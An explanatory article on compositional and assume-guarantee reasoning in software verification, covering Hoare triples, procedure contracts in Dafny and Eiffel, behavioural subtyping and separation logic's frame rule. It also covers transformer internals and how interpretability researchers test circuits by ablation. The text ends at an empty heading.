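# Compositional and assume-guarantee reasoning in software verification, and its counterpart in trained neural networks

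## Proving things about programs and looking inside networks: the background

Software verification is the branch of computer science that deals with proving that programs behave as their designers intended. Compositional reasoning is a method of doing this by proving something about each part of a program separately, then combining the results into a proof about the whole. Assume-guarantee reasoning is compositional reasoning for parts that depend on one another. The proof about one part assumes that its surroundings behave in a stated way, and other proofs have to show that they do. Researchers also try to explain trained neural networks part by part, though it is much less clear that their explanations combine.

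The idea of proving a program correct is almost as old as the programmable computer. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces it from a 1949 paper by Alan Turing through a 1967 paper by Robert Floyd to Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A slightly altered form of Hoare's notation is still in use.

### Testing and proving

A programmer who tests a function runs it on some chosen inputs and checks the results, which usually leaves a great many inputs unchecked. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and trying a billion of them every second would take some 585 years. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that none are left. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* records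 an exception that Dijkstra allowed, which is that trying every input amounts to a proof when there are few enough of them.

A proof covers all inputs at once by reasoning, much as algebra proves an identity for every number without trying any. The survey *Reasoning and Verification* (Beckert and Hähnle, 2014) defines functional correctness to mean that every possible run of the system, from every possible input and starting state, satisfies a description of what the system should do.

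Such a proof concerns only the program text. The compiler or the machine that runs the program may still be faulty, so Beckert and Hähnle hold that verification cannot replace testing in every case. Machines can also differ in their arithmetic. Hoare notes that adding 1 to the largest number a computer can represent may halt the program on one machine, leave the result at the maximum on another, and wrap round to zero on a third. A proof that relies on one of these behaviours does not apply to a machine with another, so Hoare asks that the proof list the behaviour among its assumptions.

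### States, specifications and triples

A program's state is the value of every variable and the contents of any memory the program uses at one moment of a run. An assertion is a statement that is true or false of a state, such as "r is less than y". A specification is a precise statement of what a program or component must do, and the most common form pairs two assertions. The precondition must hold before the code runs, and the postcondition must hold afterwards. For a square-root routine, the precondition might be that the input is not negative, and the postcondition that the output is the input's square root.

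A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if condition P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. (Hoare put the braces around the program instead.) Code that runs forever satisfies every triple, because Q only has to hold if C finishes.

Triples come with rules for deriving new ones. The assignment rule works backwards. The instruction x := f gives x the value of f, so whatever should hold of x afterwards must hold of f beforehand. For "r < 10" to hold after r := r − y, "r − y < 10" must hold before it. Hoare's rule of consequence lets a proof discard information. If the code establishes Q, it also establishes anything that follows from Q, and if P suffices as a starting point, so does anything that implies P.

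### A loop worked through by hand

Hoare's example uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y. All variables hold non-negative whole numbers; q will be the quotient and r the remainder.

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y. With x = 17 and y = 5, the run looks like this:

| Moment | r | q | r + 5 × q |
|---|---|---|---|
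| before the loop | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| after pass 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| after pass 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| after pass 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

Both r and q change on every pass, but the last column stays the same. The statement x = r + y × q is a loop invariant, meaning that it holds before the loop starts and each pass preserves it. The proof takes a few lines.

Just before the loop, r equals x and q equals 0, so r + y × q equals x and the invariant holds.

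Now suppose the invariant x = r + y × q holds at the start of some pass, and the test y ≤ r has just succeeded. To show that the invariant also holds at the end of the pass, we work backwards through the body. For it to hold after q := q + 1, x = r + y × (q + 1) must hold before that instruction. For this to be true after r := r − y, x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1) must hold before r := r − y runs. The right-hand side multiplies out to r − y + y × q + y, which is r + y × q, so this condition is the invariant we assumed at the start. The proof also needs the loop test, because there are no negative numbers and r − y makes sense only if y ≤ r.

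The loop can end only when y ≤ r is false, which means r < y. This condition and the invariant together make up the postcondition.

The argument does not depend on the number of passes, so the same few lines cover 17 divided by 5 and 17 million divided by 5, which takes 3.4 million passes. Hoare's fully formal version has twelve numbered lines, and he calls it "excessively tedious". Finding the invariant is usually the harder task. "r is not negative" is also an invariant of this loop, but it is useless because the postcondition does not follow from it.

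The triple covers only runs that finish, so it does not establish that the program stops. If y is 0, the test 0 ≤ r always succeeds and the loop never ends, but the triple is still true. Hoare acknowledges that his rules give no basis for proving that a program stops, so termination needs a separate argument. If y is at least 1, r falls by at least 1 on every pass and cannot fall below 0, so the loop must end.

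### Two pieces of code in sequence

The proof above dealt with the two opening assignments and the loop separately, and then joined them. Hoare's rule of composition permits this:

If {P} C1 {R} and {R} C2 {Q}, then {P} C1; C2 {Q}.

In the example, C1 is the pair of opening assignments, C2 is the loop, and the middle assertion R is x = r + y × q. The same rule covers longer sequences of commands, because C2 can itself be a sequence.

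R is already a small interface between the two pieces of code. Suppose a programmer speeds up the division by starting from a guess g, chosen so that y × g is at most x, and opens with q := g and r := x − y × g. R still holds after these lines, so the proof of the loop needs no change. The programmer could also replace the loop with a cleverer one, and the opening wouldn't need to be checked again as long as the new loop gets from the same R to the same Q.

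The middle assertion R also omits two facts that hold after the original opening lines, q = 0 and r = x, so the proof of the loop may not use them. A loop proof that relied on q = 0 would have broken as soon as the programmer introduced the guess. Hoare saw the same benefit for subroutines, which are named pieces of code that other code calls. A subroutine's proof becomes a lemma in the proof of every caller, and the subroutine can be replaced by any other that meets the same specification. This is the idea behind the procedure contract.

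### Why following every path fails

Instead of using middle assertions, one could try to check every path through the program, where a path is the sequence of instructions that one run executes. If the choices are independent, each if-statement doubles the number of paths, so forty in a row give 2^40 paths, a little over a trillion. A tool that checks a million paths a second would need almost 13 days for forty if-statements and about 36,500 years for sixty. A loop with no fixed limit on its passes can give a program infinitely many paths, as Anand, Godefroid and Tillmann (2007) point out in *Demand-Driven Compositional Symbolic Execution*.

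Counting states is no better. Ten 32-bit variables can take 2^320 combinations of values, a number with 97 digits.

If the same forty if-statements are divided among ten procedures, four to each, then each procedure has 2^4, or 16, paths, and the ten have 160 in total. After checking the 16 paths of the first procedure, the prover writes down one statement that covers all their outcomes. Work on the second procedure starts from that statement instead of from 16 separate endings, so the path counts add instead of multiplying. With n parts of at most b paths each, the prover checks at most n × b paths, compared with as many as b^n for the undivided program.

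Godefroid's *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* (2007) applied this argument to a tool that searches for inputs to drive a C program down each possible path. The tool examines functions separately and records each one as a summary, a formula made of preconditions on the inputs and postconditions on the outputs. In one example, a function looks for a character in a string of at most m characters, and its caller tests the result. Exploring the two together takes 3m − 1 runs, and exploring them separately takes 2m + 3. The counts are equal at m = 4, and at m = 1,000 they are 2,999 and 2,003. The gain is modest because the example has only two functions and the caller has just three paths. In a preliminary trial on part of the message parser in oSIP, an open-source library of about 30,000 lines, the number of runs with summaries grew only in proportion to the size of the message. The messages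 were small, so the trial doesn't show how far this trend continues.

Godefroid's summary of the search function has a separate entry for each position where the character might appear, so it grows with the string. He notes that a loop invariant would remove this growth. One formula then covers strings of any length: the result is either the first position in the string that holds the character, or −1 if the string doesn't contain it.

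An incomplete summary of a function can also be useful. Anand and colleagues take a function that returns x when x is positive, 100 when x is 0, and −x otherwise. Its caller applies it to two inputs, p and q, and fails if the first result is larger than the second and p is positive. A single run with both inputs at 1 explores only the positive branch. From that branch alone, a constraint solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a formula) can find that p = 2 and q = 1 trigger the failure.

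The solver has to work with formulas that grow with b, and in the worst case its running time is exponential in their size, so some of the difficulty moves from the number of paths into the formulas. Beckert and Hähnle stress that somebody also has to identify suitable components, specify each one, and show that the specifications together imply the property wanted of the whole. They add that a system that was not designed with verification in mind may not divide well, because its components may be the wrong size or too interdependent.

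### What is inside a trained network

A neural network is also a program that a computer executes step by step. Its designers choose the pattern of arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers in that pattern, the weights, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out what networks have learned by examining their internal computation. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

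A network computes in layers, each of which takes in vectors (lists of numbers) and produces new ones for later layers. A component's activation is the vector it passes on for a given input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations vary with the input.

Present-day language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding step turns each token into a vector. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each position in the text, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. A standard layer does so twice, first through its attention heads and then through a block called an MLP. If h is the running vectors on entry, then

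h′ = h + Attention(h), and the layer's output is h′ + MLP(h′).

Applying this layer after layer shows that the final vector is the original embedding plus everything that every component added along the way. (The formula omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which Barez and colleagues also leave out.)

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes three shorter vectors from each running vector, called the query, the key and the value. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted average of the values, converts the result back to full length and adds it to the running vector at the current position. A layer has many heads, which work in parallel, and the model adds up their outputs.

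The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple function to each entry (replacing negative numbers with 0, for example), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Barez and colleagues associate attention mainly with routing information, and MLPs with transforming it and often with recalling facts.

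After the last layer, the unembedding step turns the running vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single head often works with only 64 or 128 of them. Two heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without interfering with each other. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Space is still limited, because halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLP layers combined have about 100 times as many neurons (the entries of their longer internal vectors) as the stream has dimensions.

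Because the final vector is a sum, its terms can look more independent than they are. For example, suppose the running vector has two entries. The embedding is (1, 0), a head adds (0, 2), and the MLP after it adds (−1, 1), for a total of (0, 3). If the head had added nothing, the MLP would have received (1, 0) instead of (1, 2) and might have added something different. So subtracting the head's term from the total does not show what the network would have done without the head.

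Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it. They remove its contribution, or replace it with a fixed value, such as its average over many inputs, or with its activation from another input, then run the network again to see what changes in the output. If the logits for the right answer drop, the component mattered for that input.

A circuit is a sparse part of a network's graph of components that, according to the researchers who identify it, is responsible for a particular behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual way to construct this graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, and an arrow joins two components wherever the output of one can feed into the other. Arrows also join layers that are far apart, because everything goes through the shared stream.

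For example, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models with at least two attention layers. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before it. A head in a later layer attends to a position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. If "Barack Obama" has already appeared, the pair raises the logit for "Obama" when "Barack" comes up again. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit on a dataset of prompts that call for the behaviour, and count it a success if it recovers the full model's performance on that dataset. Such a result covers only the prompts in the dataset, just as a software test covers only the inputs tried.

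Software proofs scale to large programs because people specify what each part guarantees at its interfaces with the others. Nobody wrote such guarantees for a trained network, so the question is whether anything inside the network can serve the same purpose.

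## Contracts between a procedure and its callers

In the division program, one assertion connected two pieces of code that always run in the same order. A procedure, or subroutine, may have many callers that pass it different inputs, and some may be written after it, so it needs an interface that does not depend on any one caller.

### What a contract contains

A contract consists of a precondition, a postcondition and a frame condition. The frame condition lists the memory that the procedure may change, and everything else must stay as it was.

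Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, took the idea of a contract from business. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares a procedure to a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kg and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation benefits the other. For example, the courier need not deal with packages over 5 kg. Meyer also rules out hidden clauses, so a customer who meets the listed conditions is entitled to the delivery.

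### The rule for calls

A proof uses each contract in two ways. *Function Contracts and Modular Verification*, part of the documentation for the program-checking tool ESBMC, calls them "enforce" and "replace".

To enforce a contract, the prover works through the body of the procedure once:

1. Assume the precondition.
2. Follow the instructions in the body.
3. Check that the postcondition holds and that nothing outside the frame has changed.

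To replace a call by the contract, the prover ignores the body and takes these steps wherever the call occurs:

1. Check that the precondition holds at that point.
2. Discard all facts about the memory that the procedure may change.
3. Assume the postcondition.

In an example from the introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a procedure takes two integers, x and y, and returns x + y as "more" and x − y as "less". Its postcondition is less < x < more. Dafny rejects this version because y could be 0 or negative. With the precondition 0 < y, Dafny proves the postcondition.

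Suppose a caller passes 10 and 3. The prover checks that 0 < 3 and may then assume that less < 10 < more. The actual results are 7 and 13, but the caller's proof cannot use these values because the contract does not contain them.

The prover checks each body once, and checking a call takes the same effort however much code lies beneath it. Both halves of the rule are necessary because the caller's proof assumes what the body's proof establishes. Tinelli (2018) points out in *Contract-based Compositional Verification of Infinite-State Reactive Systems* that an analysis which only replaces parts with their contracts assumes those parts are correct.

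### A search that relies on a sort

Binary search finds a value in an array, which is a numbered row of elements, by looking at the middle element first. If that element is too small, the search discards it and everything before it. If it is too large, the search discards it and everything after it. It then repeats the step on what remains. The search works only if the elements are in ascending order. In the array 7, 3, 5, a search for 7 looks at the 3, discards it and the 7 before it, looks at the 5, and wrongly reports that 7 is absent.

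The Dafny program below sorts an array and then uses binary search to check whether a value occurs in it. Dafny calls a procedure a "method". The keyword `requires` introduces a precondition, `ensures` introduces a postcondition, and `modifies` lists the memory that a method may change. The arrow `==>` means "implies", `<==>` means "exactly when", and `old(a[..])` means the contents of the array when the call began.

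```
predicate Ascending(a: array<int>)
  reads a
{ forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j] }

method Sort(a: array<int>)
  modifies a
  ensures Ascending(a)

method Search(a: array<int>, v: int) returns (i: int)
  requires Ascending(a)
  ensures i >= 0 ==> i < a.Length && a[i] == v
  ensures i < 0 ==> v !in a[..]

method Occurs(a: array<int>, v: int) returns (found: bool)
  modifies a
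  ensures found <==> v in old(a[..])
{
  Sort(a);
  var i := Search(a, v);
  found := i >= 0;
}
```

The listing omits the bodies of `Sort` and `Search` because the proof of `Occurs` cannot use them. The call to `Search` passes its check because `Search` requires ascending order and `Sort` guarantees it, but the proof of `Occurs` as a whole fails.

To see why, suppose the body of `Sort` writes 0 into every position. The array 0, 0, 0 is in ascending order, so this body meets the contract. If the array starts as 7, 3, 5 and the caller asks about 3, `Sort` overwrites the 3, `Search` correctly finds no 3 among the zeros, and `Occurs` wrongly reports that 3 is absent. If the caller asks about 0, `Occurs` wrongly reports that it is present. The proof would still fail if `Sort` had a correct body, because the rule for calls has to allow for every body that meets the contract.

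`Sort` needs a second postcondition:

```
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
```

A multiset is a collection that ignores order but counts repeats, so this line means that the array holds the same elements as before, each the same number of times. The proof now has four steps:

1. After `Sort`, the array is in ascending order and has its original elements.
2. Ascending order is the precondition of `Search`.
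3. `Search` has no `modifies` clause, so the array is the same after the search as before it.
4. If `Search` returns a position, v is in the sorted array and therefore was in the original. If it returns a negative number, v is not in the sorted array and therefore was not in the original.

`Occurs` would still answer correctly under a weaker contract that let the sort turn 3, 3, 5 into 3, 5, 5, because the set of values is the same. A caller that wanted the middle value would get 5 instead of 3. In *Developing Verified Programs with Dafny*, Dafny's designer, Rustan Leino, uses the stronger, multiset condition for a small procedure that sorts three numbers with up to three swaps. Another of his examples copies the elements of a tree into an array, and its contract specifies neither their order nor how often each one appears. He treats the strength of a contract as an engineering choice, in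 which more assurance takes more work.

### From Hoare's rule to Dafny

The rule for calls goes back to Hoare's *Procedures and Parameters* (1971). His version also covers recursive procedures, which call themselves. When proving that the body of such a procedure meets its specification, the prover may assume that the recursive calls inside it do too.

This is sound, though it looks circular, because a Hoare triple concerns only runs that finish. Such a run contains finitely many nested calls. The innermost call makes no further calls, so the proof covers it without the assumption. The call around it then relies on a contract already shown to hold for the inner call, and so on outwards. As with loops, termination needs a separate proof, which Dafny requires for recursion.

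A second rule extends the result to calls with other inputs, with restrictions. Suppose a procedure sets x to v + 1, with the postcondition x = v + 1. If a caller uses the same variable a for both x and v, the postcondition becomes a = a + 1, which is false. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty years of Hoare's logic*, list the condition that excludes this call: the inputs that a procedure only reads may not mention a variable that it changes.

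They also describe the first substantial use of the recursion rule, Foley and Hoare's 1971 proof of Quicksort. Quicksort puts the small elements of a stretch of an array on the left and the large ones on the right, then calls itself on each side. Its specification requires it to sort the stretch and leave everything outside the stretch untouched. Without the second requirement, the call that sorts the right side might undo the work of the call that sorted the left.

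In Eiffel, Meyer made specifications part of the program, whereas in Hoare's work they were part of a proof on paper. The programmer writes them as `require` and `ensure` clauses, which the compiler can turn into checks that run with the program. For each class (a kind of object, together with its procedures), the programmer chooses whether to check nothing, preconditions only, preconditions and postconditions, or more. A class can also have an invariant, a condition that each of its objects must satisfy whenever no procedure is at work on it. Meyer credits Floyd, Hoare and Dijkstra with the underlying ideas and notes that earlier research languages such as Euclid and Alphard had assertions. He presents the use of assertions in an object-oriented language as new, especially their treatment of inheritance, which lets one class take over and alter the procedures of another.

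Run-time checks find violations only on the inputs that occur, and they can slow a program down. Checking that a million elements are in ascending order takes 999,999 comparisons, whereas the binary search needs at most 20 passes through its loop.

*JML* (Leavens, Baker and Ruby, 1999) brought contracts to Java, which had none. JML, the Java Modeling Language, is a notation that programmers add to ordinary Java code. According to Leavens (2005), it is meant to let many tools share the same contracts, so that one can check them at run time and another can try to prove them.

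SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada for software in which failures have serious consequences, relies mainly on proof. It leaves out features of Ada that make programs hard to reason about, so that its tools can check contracts before the program runs. *Behavioral Interface Specification Languages*, by Hatcliff, Leavens and colleagues, surveys JML, SPARK and similar languages.

Dafny made this kind of proof largely automatic for complete specifications. Leino explained in *Dafny* (2010) that people had usually proved full functional correctness by hand or with interactive proof assistants, in which a person guides each proof, and had used automatic solvers for more limited tasks. Dafny turns the code and its contract into formulas, called verification conditions, and passes them to an SMT solver, a constraint solver that can handle arithmetic, arrays and the like. Leino (2016) explains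 in lecture notes how to build such a verifier.

A small case is the absolute-value procedure `Abs`, which returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. If its postcondition is that the result is at least 0, there is one condition to prove for each branch:

if x < 0, then 0 ≤ −x; and if x ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ x.

The verifier uses the solver to search for a value of x that makes this false. There is none, so the contract holds for every whole number. When the solver stops without an answer, the programmer has to find out whether the code is wrong or the proof is too hard for the tool. In the second case, *Accessible Software Verification with Dafny* (Leino, 2017) recommends supplying hints, such as a loop invariant or a lemma.

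Dafny also has ghost variables, which exist only for the specification and which the compiler leaves out of the finished program. Leino's example is a queue stored in an array, with two numbers marking where it starts and ends. The queue sometimes has to move to a larger array. So that callers don't need to know any of this, the class has a ghost variable, `Contents`, which holds the queue as a plain sequence. The contract for adding an element d is that `Contents` becomes its old value with d at the end. A class invariant connects `Contents` to the array. Hoare had used this idea in 1972, when he proved an implementation correct using a function from the stored data to a simpler mathematical value.

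### Replacing one procedure with another

Programmers often replace a procedure with a faster or more general one, and would like to avoid proving every caller again. Suppose the old procedure has precondition P and postcondition Q, and the new one has P′ and Q′. The callers' proofs still hold if

P implies P′, and Q′ implies Q.

The old precondition P must imply the new precondition P′, and the new postcondition Q′ must imply the old postcondition Q. Then, by Hoare's rule of consequence, a new body that takes every state satisfying P′ to a state satisfying Q′ also takes every state satisfying P to one satisfying Q, which is all that the callers' proofs rely on.

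For example, a linear search, which looks at each element in turn, has the same postconditions as `Search` and no precondition, so it can replace `Search` in any program. The reverse replacement is unsafe because a caller of the linear search may pass an unsorted array. The contracts do not specify speed, so replacing `Search` with a linear search may make a program much slower even though its proof still holds.

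In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing worked out this condition for objects. They required that any property provable about objects of one type also hold for objects of its subtypes, the types that a program may use in place of the original type. They start from a bag, a container whose `get` operation removes an arbitrary element. A stack can stand in for a bag because it always removes the element that arrived last, which a bag is allowed to remove. A queue, which removes the element that arrived first, can also stand in for a bag. But a stack and a queue can't stand in for each other, because after a program puts in 1 and then 2, a stack returns 2 and a queue returns 1.

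When several parts of a program share an object, conditions on the individual operations are not enough. In one of Liskov and Wing's examples, a set has an insert operation but no delete, so it can only grow. A user of this set can prove that a value in it will still be there later. If a programmer substitutes a set that also has a delete operation, every old operation still meets its contract, but the user's proof is no longer valid because another part of the program may delete the value. Liskov and Wing therefore also require a subtype to preserve such facts about an object's history.

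Meyer had already built the conditions on preconditions and postconditions into Eiffel. He describes a class that overrides an inherited procedure as a subcontractor, which must honour the original contractor's promises. A caller may not know that there is a subcontractor, since which version runs can depend on the object used at run time. The overriding version cannot have a plain `require` or `ensure` clause. Instead, `require else` adds an alternative to the inherited precondition, which can only weaken it, and `ensure then` adds a condition to the inherited postcondition, which can only strengthen it.

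### Who is at fault

A contract also determines who has to fix a failure. In Meyer's scheme, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the procedure. If a program passes the unsorted array 7, 3, 5 to `Search` and gets a wrong answer, the bug is in the program. If it passes 3, 5, 7 and `Search` reports that 5 is absent, the bug is in `Search`. Without a contract, the author of `Search` and the author of the caller could each reasonably expect the other to have sorted the array.

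Meyer used this division of responsibility to argue against defensive programming, the practice of having every procedure check its inputs in case the caller did not. He objected that the extra checks add code, and so more places for errors. Under a contract, each condition is the responsibility of either the caller, if it is in the precondition, or the procedure body, but not both. The caller need not test for the condition either. In `Occurs`, for example, the array is in ascending order because `Sort` has just run.

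The same reasoning explains why Eiffel checks only preconditions by default. Programmers usually have some confidence in a library by the time they release it, but the new code that calls it is likely to contain mistakes, which show up as bad inputs. With static proof, the programmer learns of the fault before the program runs, as an error at the call or in the body.

This scheme does not identify who is at fault in two situations. The first is when the contract itself is wrong. In the sorting example with zeros, `Sort` met its contract and `Occurs` called it properly, but the result was wrong, so the two programmers have to agree on a better contract. The second is when several processes run at once. Meyer describes a caller that checks that a queue has room and then adds an element, while another process fills the queue in between. The caller checked the precondition as required, but it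 was false by the time the call took effect.

### Types, tests and comments

A type, such as "takes an array of whole numbers", also describes what a procedure does, and a compiler checks it automatically, but it usually covers much less than a contract. For example, the version of `Sort` that writes zeros has the right type but does not sort. Liskov and Wing make the same point about stacks and queues, which can offer operations with identical names and types but behave differently.

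Hillel Wayne, who writes about software, considers the rule for replacing types equivalent to the rule for contracts, because accepting at least the same types of input means having a precondition that is no stronger. The two rules do have the same form, but they differ in what the programmer can express. In most languages, a type cannot express that an array holds the same elements as before.

The proof of a contract covers the inputs that tests leave out, but proofs and tests can also be used together. Leino ends his queue example with a short program that puts in 5 and 12, takes one element out, and asserts that it is 5. The verifier proves this assertion using only the contracts of the queue's operations, without running the program, so the program tests whether those contracts are strong enough to be useful.

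A comment can contain the same information as a contract, but nothing checks it. If a programmer changes the code and forgets to update the comment, later readers will rely on something that is no longer true. The comment on Go's binary search says that the input must be in increasing order, and *Binary Search*, a tutorial for the Viper verification tools, rewrites this comment as a contract. The comment also says that the search returns the earliest matching position. `Search` above doesn't guarantee this. With the usual algorithm, it returns position 1 when searching for 4 in the array 4, 4, 4 (counting from 0), while the Go version returns position 0.

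### How contracts fail

The most common problem is a contract too weak for its callers. If the only postcondition of `Abs` is that the result is at least 0, a caller cannot prove that `Abs(3)` is 3, because a body that always returns 0 would meet the same contract. The verifier then reports a possible error that the actual code never produces. ESBMC's documentation calls this a spurious counterexample and advises strengthening the postcondition or narrowing the frame. The cause is easy to miss because the error appears in the caller. To help find it, Tinelli's tool retries the proof with a part's real body in place of its contract. If the proof then succeeds, the contract was probably too weak.

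A procedure may satisfy its postcondition for only one input. An exercise in the Dafny guide keeps the postcondition of `Abs` (the result is x if x is at least 0, and −x if x is negative) but changes the body to return x + 2. If x is at least 0, x + 2 never equals x. If x is negative, x + 2 equals −x only when x = −1. The procedure therefore needs the precondition x = −1.

If the body returns x + 1 instead, the equation x + 1 = −x gives x = −1/2, which is not a whole number, so the only precondition that works is one that is always false. Dafny accepts the procedure with that precondition because there is no input for which the body could fail, but the proof is useless because no caller can pass the check. In a real program, the contradiction may be spread over several conditions that each look sensible. Writing at least one caller, as Leino does for his queue, exposes the contradiction.

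The last kind of failure does not show up in the verifier's output. The guide to Dafny describes the tool as replacing the burden of writing bug-free code with that of writing bug-free specifications. The version of `Sort` that writes zeros has a correct proof, and nothing would have looked wrong if nobody had written `Occurs`. This applies whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. The verifier checks the code against the contract, but only someone who knows what the procedure is for can judge whether the contract specifies the right behavior.

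A contract can also describe the right result in terms that do not match the machine. According to a tutorial by LEAP at Chapman, Dafny's integers have no upper limit, which removes a class of bugs from binary search. A programmer might copy the verified algorithm into a language with signed 32-bit integers, where the largest value is 2,147,483,647. The code finds the middle position by adding the two ends of the remaining range and halving the sum. In an array of more than about 1.07 billion elements, that sum can exceed the limit, and the search may then look outside the array.

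## Shared memory, separation logic and the frame rule

To use a contract's frame condition, a prover must work out which of the caller's facts concern memory that the procedure cannot change. This is easy for ordinary variables, which change only when code assigns to them by name. But programs also access memory through addresses, and then the names in the code don't reliably show which memory an assignment changes.

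### Two names for one cell

In Hoare logic, if y = 3 holds before x := 4, it still holds afterwards, because the assignment does not mention y. The general form is the rule of constancy:

If {P} C {Q}, then {P and R} C {Q and R}, provided that C assigns to no variable in R.

Reynolds explains in *Separation Logic* (2002) that proofs of large programs depend on the frame rule. The proof of a command C need only cover the variables that C uses, and the rule then adds whatever else is true where C runs.

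A pointer is a variable whose value is the address of a memory cell. If [x] stands for the contents of the cell at address x, the rule fails for these two lines:

```
[y] := 3
[x] := 4
```

After the first line, the cell at y contains 3. The second line does not mention y, so by the rule the cell should still contain 3 at the end. But if x and y both hold the address 10, the second line overwrites the 3 with a 4. Having two names for the same memory is called aliasing.

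Aliasing also caused the false result a = a + 1, when a caller passed one variable for both x and v. A restriction on calls excludes that case, because the repeated name is visible in the text of the call. But whether two pointers are equal usually depends on values computed at run time.

### Assertions about pieces of memory

Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic for programs with pointers, around 2000. It divides a program's state into the variables and the heap, the set of memory cells in use, each with an address and contents. A program can allocate new cells and read, write or free the cells in use. If it tries to access any other cell, it aborts with a memory fault.

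An assertion can describe the whole heap or a piece of it. There are three basic forms:

- emp means that the piece contains no cells.
- x ↦ v, pronounced "x points to v", means that the piece consists of exactly one cell, which has address x and contains v. If the contents don't matter, one writes x ↦ −.
- P ∗ Q, the separating conjunction, means that the piece divides into two parts with no cell in common, and that P holds of one part and Q of the other.

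O'Hearn's review *Separation Logic* (2019) gives an example in which x is 10 and y is 42. Cell 10 contains 42 and cell 42 contains 10, so x ↦ y ∗ y ↦ x is true. The cells can point to each other because ∗ separates cells without limiting what they contain. But x ↦ 1 ∗ x ↦ 1 is always false, because a single cell cannot be in both parts of the heap. If an ordinary "and" joined x ↦ 3 and y ↦ 3, both would describe the same one-cell heap, so x and y would have to be equal.

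Each instruction that uses the heap has a short axiom. These are the ones for writing, allocating and freeing a cell:

```
{x ↦ −}  [x] := v     {x ↦ v}
{emp}    x := new(v)  {x ↦ v}
{x ↦ −}  free(x)      {emp}
```

(In the axiom for allocation, v must not mention x.) After free(x), the proof no longer has x ↦ −, which is the precondition for writing to x or freeing it. So a program that uses a cell after freeing it, or frees it twice, has no proof.

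### The frame rule

The axioms each describe a single cell. The frame rule extends them to larger heaps:

If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}, provided that C assigns to no variable in R.

Applied to the second line of the counterexample, with y ↦ 3 as R, it gives

{x ↦ − ∗ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3}.

This triple is true. If x and y are equal, the precondition is false, so the triple does not cover that case. A proof that uses it must first show that the two cells are different.

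The frame rule relies on a stricter meaning of the triple. In separation logic, {P} C {Q} also requires that C commits no memory fault when it starts with only the cells P describes. P must therefore cover every cell C reads, writes or frees, except those C allocates itself. These cells and the ones C allocates are C's footprint. For example, {emp} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4} is false because the precondition does not include the cell at x.

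Reynolds's argument for the soundness of the rule goes as follows:

1. Suppose the heap satisfies P ∗ R. Then it divides into a part h0 that satisfies P and a part h1 that satisfies R.
2. Because {P} C {Q} holds, C would run without a fault if h0 were the entire heap.
3. C therefore accesses no cell of h1. If it did, the run on h0 alone would look for a missing cell and fault.
4. So C does to h0 what it would have done without h1. If C finishes, Q holds of the result, and h1 has the same contents as before.
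5. R depends only on h1 and on variables that C does not change, so R still holds.

Cells that C allocates are never in h1, because allocation always picks addresses that are not in use. The condition on variables is needed for step 5. For example, let R be z ↦ x, meaning that the cell at z contains the value of x, and let C be x := x + 1. C touches no cells, but if x is 7 and the cell contains 7, then x is 8 afterwards and R is false.

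Step 3 would fail on a machine where one component could affect another's memory without accessing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the components of a trained network have footprints in this sense.

O'Hearn named the rule after the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is how to describe the effect of an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged. His principle of local reasoning is that a proof should be "confined to the cells that the program actually accesses". Hongseok Yang proved that the one-cell axioms, the frame rule and a few other rules, such as Hoare's rule of consequence, suffice to derive every true triple about these instructions.

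The rule works for whole procedures too. O'Hearn's example deletes a binary tree, in which each node holds pointers to a left and a right subtree. If r is 0, tree(r) means emp. Otherwise it means r ↦ (left, right) ∗ tree(left) ∗ tree(right). The contract is {tree(r)} deletetree(r) {emp}, and the main part of the proof is this:

```
{ r ↦ (left, right) ∗ tree(left) ∗ tree(right) }
deletetree(left)
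{ r ↦ (left, right) ∗ tree(right) }
deletetree(right)
{ r ↦ (left, right) }
free(r)
{ emp }
```

At each recursive call, the proof uses the contract for one subtree and the frame rule for everything else. Foley and Hoare's specification of Quicksort had to require explicitly that the procedure leave the rest of the array untouched. Here the contract does not need to mention the rest of memory, because the frame rule guarantees that the call leaves it unchanged.

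### A proof about two linked lists

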